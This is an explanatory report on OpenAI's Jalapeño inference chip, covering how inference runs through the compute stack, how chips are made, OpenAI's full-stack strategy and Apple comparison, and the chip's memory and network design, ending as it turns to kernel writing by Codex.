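# Jalapeño and OpenAI's push to own its full compute stack

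## How AI chips are designed, built and used

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running large language models, which it developed with the semiconductor firm Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) said it now designs chip architecture, kernels, memory systems, networking, scheduling, deployment systems and the product itself. These are parts of the compute stack, the layers that deliver AI to users, from electric power and data centres through chips, networks and software to models and products.

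### One request through the stack

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the app, which is the product layer, sends the text to a data centre and displays the reply as it arrives. Most of the computation goes into running the model, which consists of a file of billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's text. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The procedure uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

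Serving software determines where and when that calculation runs. According to *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, an article in the Engineering Leadership newsletter, OpenAI first distributes requests across the world by geography, spare capacity and chip type. Within a cluster, it then picks one running copy of the model based on load, text length and whether useful earlier results are still in memory. Each copy handles many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used serving engine, does this with continuous batching, in which new requests join a batch as soon as others finish.

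The serving engine launches kernels on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used accelerators. Each kernel is a small program that carries out one model operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and it has to fit the hardware closely. Some of the kernels for Jalapeño run to about 3,000 lines, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor, holds the model's weights and feeds them in quickly.

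The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so many chips share the work and exchange partial results over a network. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) point out that these messages are small and frequent, so the delay on each one matters more than the network's total capacity. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 accelerators, with a second rack of ordinary processors beside it. Shan and colleagues put the pair's power draw at roughly 160 kilowatts, about what 130 American homes use on average.

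The data centre supplies that power and removes the heat, usually by running liquid through metal plates in the servers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use far more than chatbots.

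### Training and inference

Everything in that example is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training comes earlier, and involves passing enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions.

Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations and a single response around 10^14, so a trillion responses take as much arithmetic as the final training run, though companies also use many times that much computing on experiments. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so it would reach a trillion responses at a thousand per user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, likewise describes cumulative inference costs as comparable to initial training costs, and in some cases higher.

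Training and inference suit different machines. A training run lasts weeks and nobody is waiting for an individual result, whereas a chatbot user expects a reply within seconds. Chip companies have still tended to treat inference hardware as a smaller version of training hardware. As of January 2026, Ma and Patterson knew of no GPU or TPU (Google's accelerator) designed solely for language-model inference. Nvidia's Rubin handles both jobs, while Jalapeño is for inference only, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

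### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the system processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, perhaps thousands of them, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the system generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must fetch the weights again for every new token, and for a single user it uses each weight only once per fetch. The arithmetic takes very little time, so decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

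The KV cache links the prefill and decode phases. Language models of this kind relate each new token to all the earlier ones, using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. To avoid recalculating these, the model stores them in a cache during prefill, then rereads the cache and adds an entry at each decode step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 140 gigabytes of weights, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000.

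The memory limit follows directly. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, write it as:

memory time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because it fits on one chip. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters, of which about 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and 4.25 bits for each expert weight. The calculation below assumes 16 bits for each of the other weights, which reproduces the published file size.

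*Worked example: the memory limit for gpt-oss-120b with one user on one chip, ignoring the KV cache*

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights read per token | 3.6 billion × 4.25 bits | 1.9 GB |
| Other weights read per token | 1.5 billion × 16 bits | 3.1 GB |
| Total read per token | 1.9 GB + 3.1 GB | 5.0 GB |
| Chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth | 5.0 GB ÷ 4 TB/s | 1.25 ms, or at most 800 tokens per second |
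| Chip with 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth | 5.0 GB ÷ 15.4 TB/s | 0.32 ms, or at most about 3,100 tokens per second |

Davies and colleagues use the lower bandwidth for a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Shan and colleagues give the higher one for Jalapeño. Both results are upper limits for a single chip, since real systems lose time to other delays. One token needs about 10 billion arithmetic operations, which the slower chip, at 2.25 million billion operations per second, could finish in under 5 microseconds, leaving its arithmetic units idle for the rest of the 1.25 milliseconds.

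Batching reduces this waste because the chip can read the weights once to serve many users. Erdil derives the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading. It equals bytes per parameter times the chip's arithmetic speed, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. For the slower chip and one-byte parameters, that is about 280 simultaneous requests. Smaller batches leave arithmetic capacity unused, while larger ones make each user wait longer without further lowering the cost per token.

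Erdil's formula assumes short texts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token, but conditions in practice are less favorable. Requests to a mixture-of-experts model use different experts, so they share fewer of the weights read from memory. Users also can't share a KV cache when their conversations differ. Davies and colleagues calculate that 32 users of Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 64,000 tokens of text each, need 504 gigabytes for their caches alone. Even with 32 users, they find only about 42 operations for each byte read, while the slower chip would need about 560 to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied.

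Hardware trends have made the mismatch worse. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit precision rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A chip's advertised arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model running on it will answer a question.

### How a chip comes into being

Chip design starts with an architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory it will have, and how data will travel between them. Engineers turn that plan into detailed circuit logic, then use specialised software to produce a physical layout of transistors and wires. The layout has to follow the rules of a specific factory's manufacturing process. Engineers simulate the design and check it for errors before the chip is made. Grunewald and Phenicie write in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing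 a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.

One company can do both steps, or it can hire a design partner to turn its architecture into a manufacturable product. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself, with some help from Broadcom. Tape-out is when the finished files go to the manufacturer. Many firms that design advanced chips own no factory. The essay *How a chip is designed* explains that these firms are called "fabless" and the manufacturers they hire are called "foundries".

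The foundry first makes photomasks, which work roughly like stencils. It coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, etches away the exposed pattern and repeats the cycle for each layer, in hundreds of steps overall. One foundry, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features.

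The next step is packaging, in which the wafer is cut into separate dies, and those that pass testing are mounted. In an AI chip, the processor die and its HBM sit on a shared base, close enough for thousands of connections between them. TSMC does this step too, using memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. HBM is the most expensive component, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. The packaged chips then undergo final testing at extreme temperatures and voltages, and system builders assemble those that pass into boards, servers and racks.

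### Merchant chips, custom chips and vertical integration

A merchant chip is an accelerator sold to any buyer, as Nvidia's and AMD's are. A custom chip, also called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), is an accelerator designed for one company's needs. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a custom chip, but it has also run models from other developers.

A company that sells chips to many customers spreads the design cost over them and adds its profit to the price. A company with its own chip avoids that margin, though it still pays one to its design partner, and it can leave out functions it will never use. But it bears the whole design cost and the risk that models will have changed by the time the chips arrive. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are the better choice for large, stable workloads and that GPUs remain the flexible default. OpenAI clearly has the volume, but the stability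 of its workload is less certain because the models change so quickly.

Designing a chip in-house is a form of vertical integration, in which a company does for itself what it could buy from suppliers or leave to customers. Integration can be partial. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres but, like Nvidia and AMD, have TSMC manufacture their chips.

### Why power often limits output

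Data-centre power currently limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does, according to Shan and colleagues. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that US generating projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation. Data-centre developers typically ask for power within two years. Utilities may make them wait, or connect them on terms that allow their power to be interrupted when the grid is under strain.

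Some doubt that the shortage will last. Ostrovsky thinks that American electricity supply will probably keep up, because power costs little next to the chips and operators can install gas turbines on site. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online that way in 122 days. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right places. Even if they are right, a site that is already running has a fixed number of megawatts until someone builds more capacity.

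A watt is one joule per second, so the number of tokens a site can produce each second equals its power in watts multiplied by the tokens it gets from each joule. If the site's power is fixed, doubling performance per watt doubles its output.

The 128 accelerators in a Jalapeño rack have a combined rating of about 90 kilowatts, while the rack and its companion draw 160. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add a further 20 to 50 percent across a whole facility. Between 37 and 47 percent of the electricity would then reach the accelerators, so a comparison based on chip ratings alone would leave out more than half of the electricity used. A site drawing one gigawatt could run roughly 530,000 to 670,000 accelerators.

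Moving data between memory and the chip takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on them takes a few. A design that moves less data can therefore be faster and use less power. Where electricity is plentiful, buyers give more weight to total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying, housing, powering and running a system over its life, so they may choose a cheaper chip over a more efficient one.

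## What OpenAI said about building the full stack, and the comparison with Apple

OpenAI says it is designing its own hardware partly because it expects chips, software and models to work better when one company plans them together. A company that only wanted cheaper or more efficient hardware could wait for suppliers to offer it.

### From one chip to a full stack

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a16z's October 2025 interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* that he had always been against vertical integration and now thought he was "just wrong about that". He said that in theory an efficient economy lets each company do one thing, but OpenAI had needed to do more for itself than it expected.

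Five days later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its own accelerators and deploy 10 gigawatts of them with Broadcom by the end of 2029. Greg Brockman, its president, said designing its own chip would let the company build what it had learned from models and products into the hardware. On a company podcast that day, Altman said OpenAI could now think "from etching the transistors all the way up to the token" in a ChatGPT answer and design the whole system, according to Newsio.

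When Broadcom handed over the first Jalapeño chips in June 2026, OpenAI called it an important step in its strategy to "build the full stack behind its models and products". It argued that working on every layer lets it tune them all towards making its models faster, more reliable and more affordable. In the announcement, Brockman spoke more modestly of "designing more of the stack ourselves". Richard Ho, who leads the hardware programme, went further in an interview with Axios: "This gives OpenAI full stack control."

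Brockman's "more of the stack" is more accurate than Ho's phrase, which overstates what OpenAI controls. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into silicon and supplies the networking, and Celestica helps with boards and racks. OpenAI can decide how those parts should fit together, but it doesn't control their supply.

When Lorica (2026) asked Ho for the project's original mission statement in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Ho replied that Altman and Brockman had decided infrastructure would be a key differentiator and wanted to lower the cost of inference. He said they had talked to a number of startups before they came to him.

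### "Build for breadth, own for leverage"

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the fullest account of the strategy in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in August 2026 on the day OpenAI released Jalapeño's first measured results. She described a single system made up of data centres, chips, models, a developer platform, products and "AI-native devices". Her rule for running it is "Build for breadth, own for leverage".

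Breadth means buying from many suppliers. Friar names ten of them, and argues that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different machines and that the lead among chipmakers keeps changing. Leverage means owning a layer of the stack where tighter integration would improve the whole system.

Owning the full stack lets OpenAI's engineers change the model, serving software, chip, memory and network together. It also gives OpenAI what Friar calls a "credible" alternative to its suppliers' accelerators, which helps it hold those suppliers to competitive prices. The engineering benefit applies only to work that runs on Jalapeño, but OpenAI can get the bargaining benefit with few chips, as long as suppliers believe it could order more. The Next Web's *OpenAI built its own AI chip. The target is Nvidia* (2026) had already raised the possibility that the chip will provide only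 a stronger negotiating position.

Friar writes that OpenAI should build where co-design creates "a meaningful advantage". As a strategy, this rule is more useful than the phrase "full stack" because it gives OpenAI a reason to leave some layers to others. But she doesn't say how large the advantage must be, so almost any later decision to build or buy could be made to fit.

### The flywheel

OpenAI argues that the benefits of integration compound. In its June announcement, it described a flywheel in which better infrastructure makes compute cheaper, cheaper compute leads to better models, better models make better products, and those products bring in more revenue to pay for more infrastructure. Each step rests on an assumption that may be wrong.

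For better infrastructure to make compute cheaper, Jalapeño has to beat the chips OpenAI could otherwise buy on total cost, and it has to do enough work to repay the cost of designing it. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has said that early samples cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Tan's company sells the chip to OpenAI, so he has an interest in the figure. Even if he is right, the effect on OpenAI's spending depends on volume:

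reduction in inference bill = share of the bill moved to Jalapeño × saving on that share

If OpenAI moved a tenth of its inference spending to Jalapeño and halved the cost of that portion, its total inference spending would fall by 5 percent. TechForge (2026) projects, without giving a source, that running ChatGPT will cost about $14 billion this year. At that level of spending, OpenAI would save about $700 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the chip programme.

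SemiAnalysis argues that Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's Rubin chips, not the older Blackwell chips in OpenAI's published comparison. Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI still had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

Jalapeño is only for inference, so the link from cheaper compute to better models is less direct than it looks. The chip can free GPUs or money for research, and it could generate the practice answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning. But Altman told a16z that when GPUs are short, OpenAI almost always gives them to research before products. If it still does, extra capacity would first go to products that had been short of compute, and research would gain less than the flywheel implies.

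Compute also has to be what limits the models. OpenAI has long believed that it is. Altman says the company discovered in 2017 that its best results came from scale. But in September 2026, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. More compute helps with some of that work, and Brockman said that much of the compute for Astra, the model OpenAI had just announced, went into safety and alignment. But a model still has to be held back when its safety work is unfinished.

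OpenAI's executives have questioned whether better models lead to better products. Brockman told Stratechery it was not clear that people who use ChatGPT instead of a search engine benefit directly from a more intelligent model. Altman said in August that AI had all the technological pieces but had not had its "iPhone moment", which he called "mostly a product failure", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

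Agents are a better prospect, since a more capable model can complete longer tasks. HotHardware cites OpenAI research in which the company's most active internal users ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Part of OpenAI's argument holds even if models stop improving, because a faster chip can improve a product by giving users the same answer sooner.

Better products then have to bring in more revenue. Friar says OpenAI will pass efficiency gains on to users, and she invokes Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource may rise when people can use it more efficiently. After a 30 percent price cut, customers would have to buy 43 percent more just to keep revenue level. Extra use by people on free plans adds to costs and brings in only advertising income, if any. Businesses may also be slow to buy. Altman said in August that the economy "has so much inertia"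 and that everyone, himself included, had been too ambitious about timelines.

OpenAI is furthest from achieving the flywheel's last step, in which revenue pays for infrastructure. Leaked accounts reported by HotHardware show revenue of about $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss near $20.9 billion, so the company had about $2.60 of operating costs for every dollar of revenue. TechForge puts OpenAI's computing commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, seven times TechForge's 2026 revenue figure of $25 billion. For now, OpenAI depends on investors and lenders to make up the difference. In *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil first AI inference chip*, Constellation Research asks whether custom silicon can pay off fast enough for OpenAI's business model.

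Jalapeño would still be useful if the loop broke, because cheaper inference would reduce OpenAI's losses even if it never led to a better model. But OpenAI would not gain the compounding advantage that Friar describes.

### What an in-house team adds

When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether Jalapeño mattered for anything beyond saving money, Brockman gave a reason that does not depend on the flywheel. He said OpenAI had talked to almost every hardware startup and vendor since 2017, telling them where models were heading and what they should build, but only some had listened. With its own team, he said, the company could go straight to the design it thought best.

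Vendors can have good reason to refuse a feature that helps only OpenAI, because their other customers would pay for silicon they never use. A refusal may mean only that the market for the feature was too small.

Early evidence suggests that OpenAI's ideas for Jalapeño were good. On several open models, the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues had been able to test, and they credit this to the close co-design of hardware and software. They were surprised that OpenAI had not specialised the chip for any one part of inference. If the design suits inference in general, vendors could adopt the same ideas, and OpenAI's lead might not last long.

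Brockman said the other benefit is what the team learns. He contrasted giving advice from a distance with having "gone through the pain", and gave the use of AI in chip design as an example. About a month before a deadline, one of OpenAI's models had produced optimisations for Jalapeño that the engineers knew were correct but had not studied. They chose to spend the month generating more. When they read the results, they found improvements that were on their own list but that they would never have got to. Brockman wants to bring this experience to suppliers as well.

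Better advice should help OpenAI, which will keep buying other companies' chips. But a supplier may hesitate to share its plans with a customer that has a rival design team. OpenAI is not trying to sell Jalapeño, though. Ho said the company needs so many of the chips that it cannot imagine selling them to anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

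### Who compared OpenAI with Apple

OpenAI did not mention Apple in its June announcement, its August results or Friar's essay. The comparison comes mainly from commentators, who have made it since the Broadcom deal of October 2025. An article on Newsio likened that deal to Apple's M-series processors: "control the semiconductors, control the experience." The article also quotes Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, on "the Apple playbook", but Das was talking about OpenAI's developer tools and its app store inside ChatGPT.

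After the June launch, TechForge compared OpenAI's approach with Apple's close coupling of its hardware and iOS. Schwartz (2026) devoted a column to the same comparison, *The most interesting thing about OpenAI's new chip isn't Nvidia — it's Apple*, and argued that OpenAI wants to control the entire AI experience. Constellation Research wrote of OpenAI's "Google and Apple envy".

Altman came closest to making the comparison in the a16z interview. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, brought up the iPhone just after Altman said he had changed his mind about vertical integration. Altman called it the most incredible product the industry had ever made, and "extraordinarily vertically integrated". He evidently admires Apple's approach, but he was not talking about chips, and the interview took place eight months before Jalapeño launched.

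### How Apple came to design its own processors

The first iPhones ran on Samsung processors. Apple bought the chip designer P.A. Semi in 2008, and in 2010 it put the A4, the first processor under its own name, into the iPad and the iPhone 4. The A4 used a CPU core licensed from the British company Arm, and Samsung manufactured the chip. Apple introduced its own CPU core with the A6 in 2012 and its own graphics processor with the A11 in 2017. It did not ship its own modem, the part that connects a phone to the mobile network, until 2025.

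Apple switched the Mac to its own processors later, releasing the first models with its M1 chip in November 2020 and replacing Intel across the range by June 2023. It never built a chip factory. TSMC began making its processors in 2014, and contractors such as Foxconn assemble most of its devices.

Because Apple also writes the operating systems, it could change hardware and software together. In 2017 it ended support for older 32-bit apps in iOS and left the circuitry to run them out of that year's A11 chip. With the M1, it added a hardware feature to support old software. Apple's Rosetta 2 program translates Mac applications made for Intel processors. Those applications rely on a stricter order of memory operations than Arm-based chips normally keep. Enforcing that order in software is slow, so Apple gave the M1 a mode that does it in hardware. A supplier with no stake in the Mac would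 have had little reason to add that mode.

Apple earns its return on this work mainly by selling devices, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue in the fiscal year ending September 2025. It does not sell its processors separately, so a better processor pays off when it lets Apple charge more for devices, sell more of them or spend less on parts.

### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

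OpenAI and Apple both design their own chips and rely on TSMC to make them, and both relied on partners for their first chip. Each knows what its software will need before an outside supplier could, and each keeps its chips for its own products. OpenAI's task is easier in one respect, because it runs its own models and can rewrite their kernels itself, while Apple had to bring thousands of outside developers over to the M1.

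The economics differ far more. Someone who buys an iPhone pays Apple up front and then supplies the electricity for nearly everything the phone does. OpenAI pays for the computing behind every ChatGPT answer, including the free ones, so Jalapeño lowers the cost of providing a service, whereas Apple's processors make the devices it sells more valuable. In that respect OpenAI is more like Google, Meta and Amazon, which Constellation Research also names as precedents.

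OpenAI also has less control than Apple over the user's experience. People reach ChatGPT through phones and computers that other companies make, under rules that Apple, Google and Microsoft set. Controlling its own chips can help OpenAI deliver answers sooner, but it doesn't let OpenAI decide what ChatGPT is allowed to access or do on a phone.

Apple also used its chips to replace a supplier completely, whereas Friar's rule commits OpenAI to keeping several. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the company will continue to deploy accelerators from Nvidia and others widely, for training as well as inference. Apple could afford to be patient because it made a profit in each of the ten years between the A4 and the M1, while OpenAI is developing its second and third generations of chip at a loss.

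Altman said in August that he was bad at killing good ideas to protect great ones. Lovejoy, in *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*, connects this with Steve Jobs's habit of refusing all but a few products. Since its early expansion, OpenAI has closed its video app Sora and its Atlas browser to save computing power and staff, but chips, data centres and devices widen the range of its work.

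### OpenAI's planned devices

Making its own devices would bring OpenAI closer to Apple's position. OpenAI acquired io, the startup of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.4 billion in stock, according to Newsio. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing The Information, reported in February that the first device, a smart speaker with a camera, was due in early 2027 and that OpenAI was also developing a smart lamp and considering glasses.

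People disagree about why OpenAI wants such devices. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive who helped create the iPod, says that Apple's privacy rules stop OpenAI from reading data about a user's surroundings on the iPhone, and that a companion gadget could collect it instead (Edwards, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, 2026). A summary of Edwards's article on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *“iPod之父”* (2026), adds that Altman has denied that Apple's privacy policy is the motive. Altman's explanation is that AI has to work through machines made for people. A computer draws a screen for human eyes, and the AI reads the screen when it could have taken the data directly.

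Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, and iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) reports that the case could complicate OpenAI's recruiting, product development and dealings with suppliers. Even if OpenAI won, its device would still depend on Apple's software when used with an iPhone, because Fadell expects it to be a screenless device with sensors that sends its data through the user's phone.

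OpenAI also wants to move some of ChatGPT's simpler computing from its servers to users' devices, according to 凤凰网. Customers would then pay for the chip and the electricity, as iPhone buyers do. The devices would need a different processor from Jalapeño, which OpenAI rates at 700 watts, because a phone runs on only a few watts.

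## How Jalapeño works and what its tests show

Jalapeño is the first real test of whether OpenAI can design better inference hardware than it can buy. OpenAI began designing the chip in mid-2024, according to Shan and colleagues, and sent the finished design for manufacture in November 2025. It unveiled the chip in June 2026 and presented measured results on 25 August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on new processors.

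### What "nine months" covers

OpenAI says its team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, while Shan and colleagues put the time at about 16 months. Both can be right because the counts start at different points. Shan and colleagues count from the first hires. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report written during the conference talk, counts from the first RTL (register-transfer level) code, the detailed circuit description that software turns into a physical layout. Counting back from November 2025 puts the first hires around July 2024 and the first RTL around February 2025. OpenAI's own timeline has an architecture concept in late 2024, so the nine-month count leaves out the months the team spent working out what kind of chip to build.

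Sixteen months is still very fast for a team designing its first chip. But Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* pointed out after the June launch that tape-out is far from a working product. Engineers still have to validate the silicon, raise the share of usable chips, integrate systems and finish the software. Another nine months passed between tape-out and the August results, and Axios reports that OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place this year.

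The August tests used the first version of the silicon, called A0. A revised version, B0, was already being manufactured, and Shan and colleagues say it improves performance per watt by roughly 25 percent.

### What AI contributed to the design

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the schedule. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes how the models improved the circuits that do Jalapeño's arithmetic. The team started with GPT-4o in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). The model's redesign of one multiplier was about 15 percent smaller in area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by a similar amount with no change in speed.

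OpenAI estimates that these changes together reduced the logic area of the vector unit, which applies one operation to a whole list of numbers, by about 13 percent. The matrix unit, which does most of a language model's arithmetic, shrank by about 10 percent. That lets designers fit about 11 percent more matrix circuitry into the same space. The vector unit figure was 8 percent in August, so these estimates depend somewhat on what OpenAI counts.

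Arithmetic circuits suit AI well because software can check that a redesigned multiplier still gives the right answers and measure its size. Greg Brockman said the method was to take components that people had already optimised and "just pour compute into it", according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. ServeTheHome reports that the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL.

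None of this shows how many of the sixteen months AI saved. OpenAI compared the AI's circuits with human-designed ones, but nobody ran the same project without AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Richard Ho has also been cautious. Futurum Group quotes him telling an industry forum that AI agents for hardware can't rely on the simple write, compile and test loop that works for software.

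A more direct estimate of the time saved comes from OpenAI's work with AMD. OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacturing, according to 凤凰网. If AMD can get this help as a partner, AI-assisted design is not in itself a reason for OpenAI to own a chip.

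### Why each core has its own memory

At the launch, OpenAI said it wanted Jalapeño to match the throughput of the leading accelerators, with latency close to that of the fastest specialised inference systems. Its engineers judged designs by how long a user waits for the last token of an answer and how many tokens the design produces per joule.

The decode phase needs memory bandwidth, but OpenAI argued at Hot Chips that existing systems waste much of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes about half a terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* explains that 128 Jalapeño chips, with a combined bandwidth of more than a petabyte per second, could read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. That would allow about 2,000 tokens per second for one user, before any techniques that produce several tokens per read. OpenAI acknowledged that its real system falls well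 short of that.

GPUs fall further short. On systems built from Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, most serving software reaches only 100 to 200 tokens per second per user with a model of that size, according to *重新设计推理芯片* by zartbot, an engineer and long-standing critic of Nvidia's designs. Zartbot blames the way GPUs handle slow memory. A GPU keeps many groups of threads ready and switches to another when one has to wait for data. When only a few users share the chip, there are too few groups to switch between, and the arithmetic units sit idle.

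The GPU's large shared cache, a fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, also adds delay. Nvidia splits this cache into two halves, and according to zartbot, making them behave as a single memory adds 200 to 400 clock cycles to some accesses. Each of these delays lasts well under a microsecond, but they add up because generating one token takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

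Jalapeño has no such shared cache. The chip has 64 core slices, each paired with its own portion of the HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The HBM4 has a total capacity of 216 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, so each core slice gets about 3.4 gigabytes and 240 gigabytes per second. Software places the model's weights and the KV cache so that each core reads mostly from the memory next to it.

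When 64 cores each multiply part of a large matrix, the system has to add up or collect their partial results before the next step can begin. These exchanges follow a few patterns known in advance, so OpenAI gave them a dedicated low-latency network. A second, general network on the chip carries everything else. With this design, poor placement slows the chip more, because a core that needs data from a distant slice has to fetch it over the slower general network.

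The matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, as in Google's TPUs. The weights stay in place while the input data flows past. A large grid is very efficient when the matrix fills it, but if a grid were 256 multipliers wide and the piece of matrix only 64, three-quarters of the multipliers would be idle. OpenAI chose to support smaller pieces, so performance drops less when a model's dimensions don't fit the grid well or the batch is small.

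OpenAI put all the computing circuitry on one die, about as large as TSMC's equipment can print. Tom's Hardware noted in June that this die was much larger than those in other inference accelerators, and suggested that OpenAI wanted to avoid the delay of moving data between dies. The chip is fastest with 4-bit numbers, at 13.4 quadrillion operations per second, and runs at about a quarter of that speed with 8-bit numbers. Many models can run at 4 bits with little loss of quality, but training usually needs more precision.

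### One network and one pool of chips

Switches connect the 128 chips in each Jalapeño rack, giving each chip 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A second set of links, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip, joins up to 16 racks into a single network of 2,048 chips. Nvidia's comparable GB300 system connects 72 GPUs.

OpenAI made the links inside the rack faster because of how models are divided across chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of every matrix and must combine results at every layer, so they need the fastest connections. In expert parallelism, chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model and send tokens to the chips with the right experts. This needs less bandwidth per chip, though delays still matter.

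The larger network looks excessive for current models. One rack has about 27 terabytes of HBM, while a model with 20 trillion parameters would need about 10 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The larger network would mostly help with the KV caches of very long texts and with spreading experts over more chips. Shan and colleagues still consider it good value because it makes up only about 10 percent of the system's cost and leaves room for much larger models or texts of several million tokens.

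OpenAI also uses the same chips for every phase of a request. Many operators of Nvidia and AMD GPUs instead assign prefill to one group of chips and decode to another, and tune each group for its job. This works well when the balance between the phases is steady, but agents shift that balance, since they may read a huge file in one step and write a short command in the next.

Suppose an operator divides 100 identical chips equally between prefill and decode, and then traffic shifts until prefill accounts for 70 percent of the work. The 50 prefill chips limit the fleet to 71 percent of the work a single pool of 100 could handle, and the decode chips are busy only 43 percent of the time. A divided fleet also has to send each request's KV cache across the network when prefill ends. With one pool, the cache stays where it is, and Jalapeño turns off the parts of the chip that a phase doesn't need.

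But Shan and colleagues point out that separating the phases significantly improves the performance of Nvidia's and AMD's chips, even when both phases run on the same type of chip. They think separation can still be the better choice where demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, but by using one pool, the company is betting that the mix of work will keep changing.

### How Codex writes the kernels

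A chip that depends on careful data placement is hard to program. For each operation, someone has to decide where every piece of a matrix goes, which core works on it, when to fetch the data and when the cores should exchange results. OpenAI gives much of this work to Codex, its coding agent.

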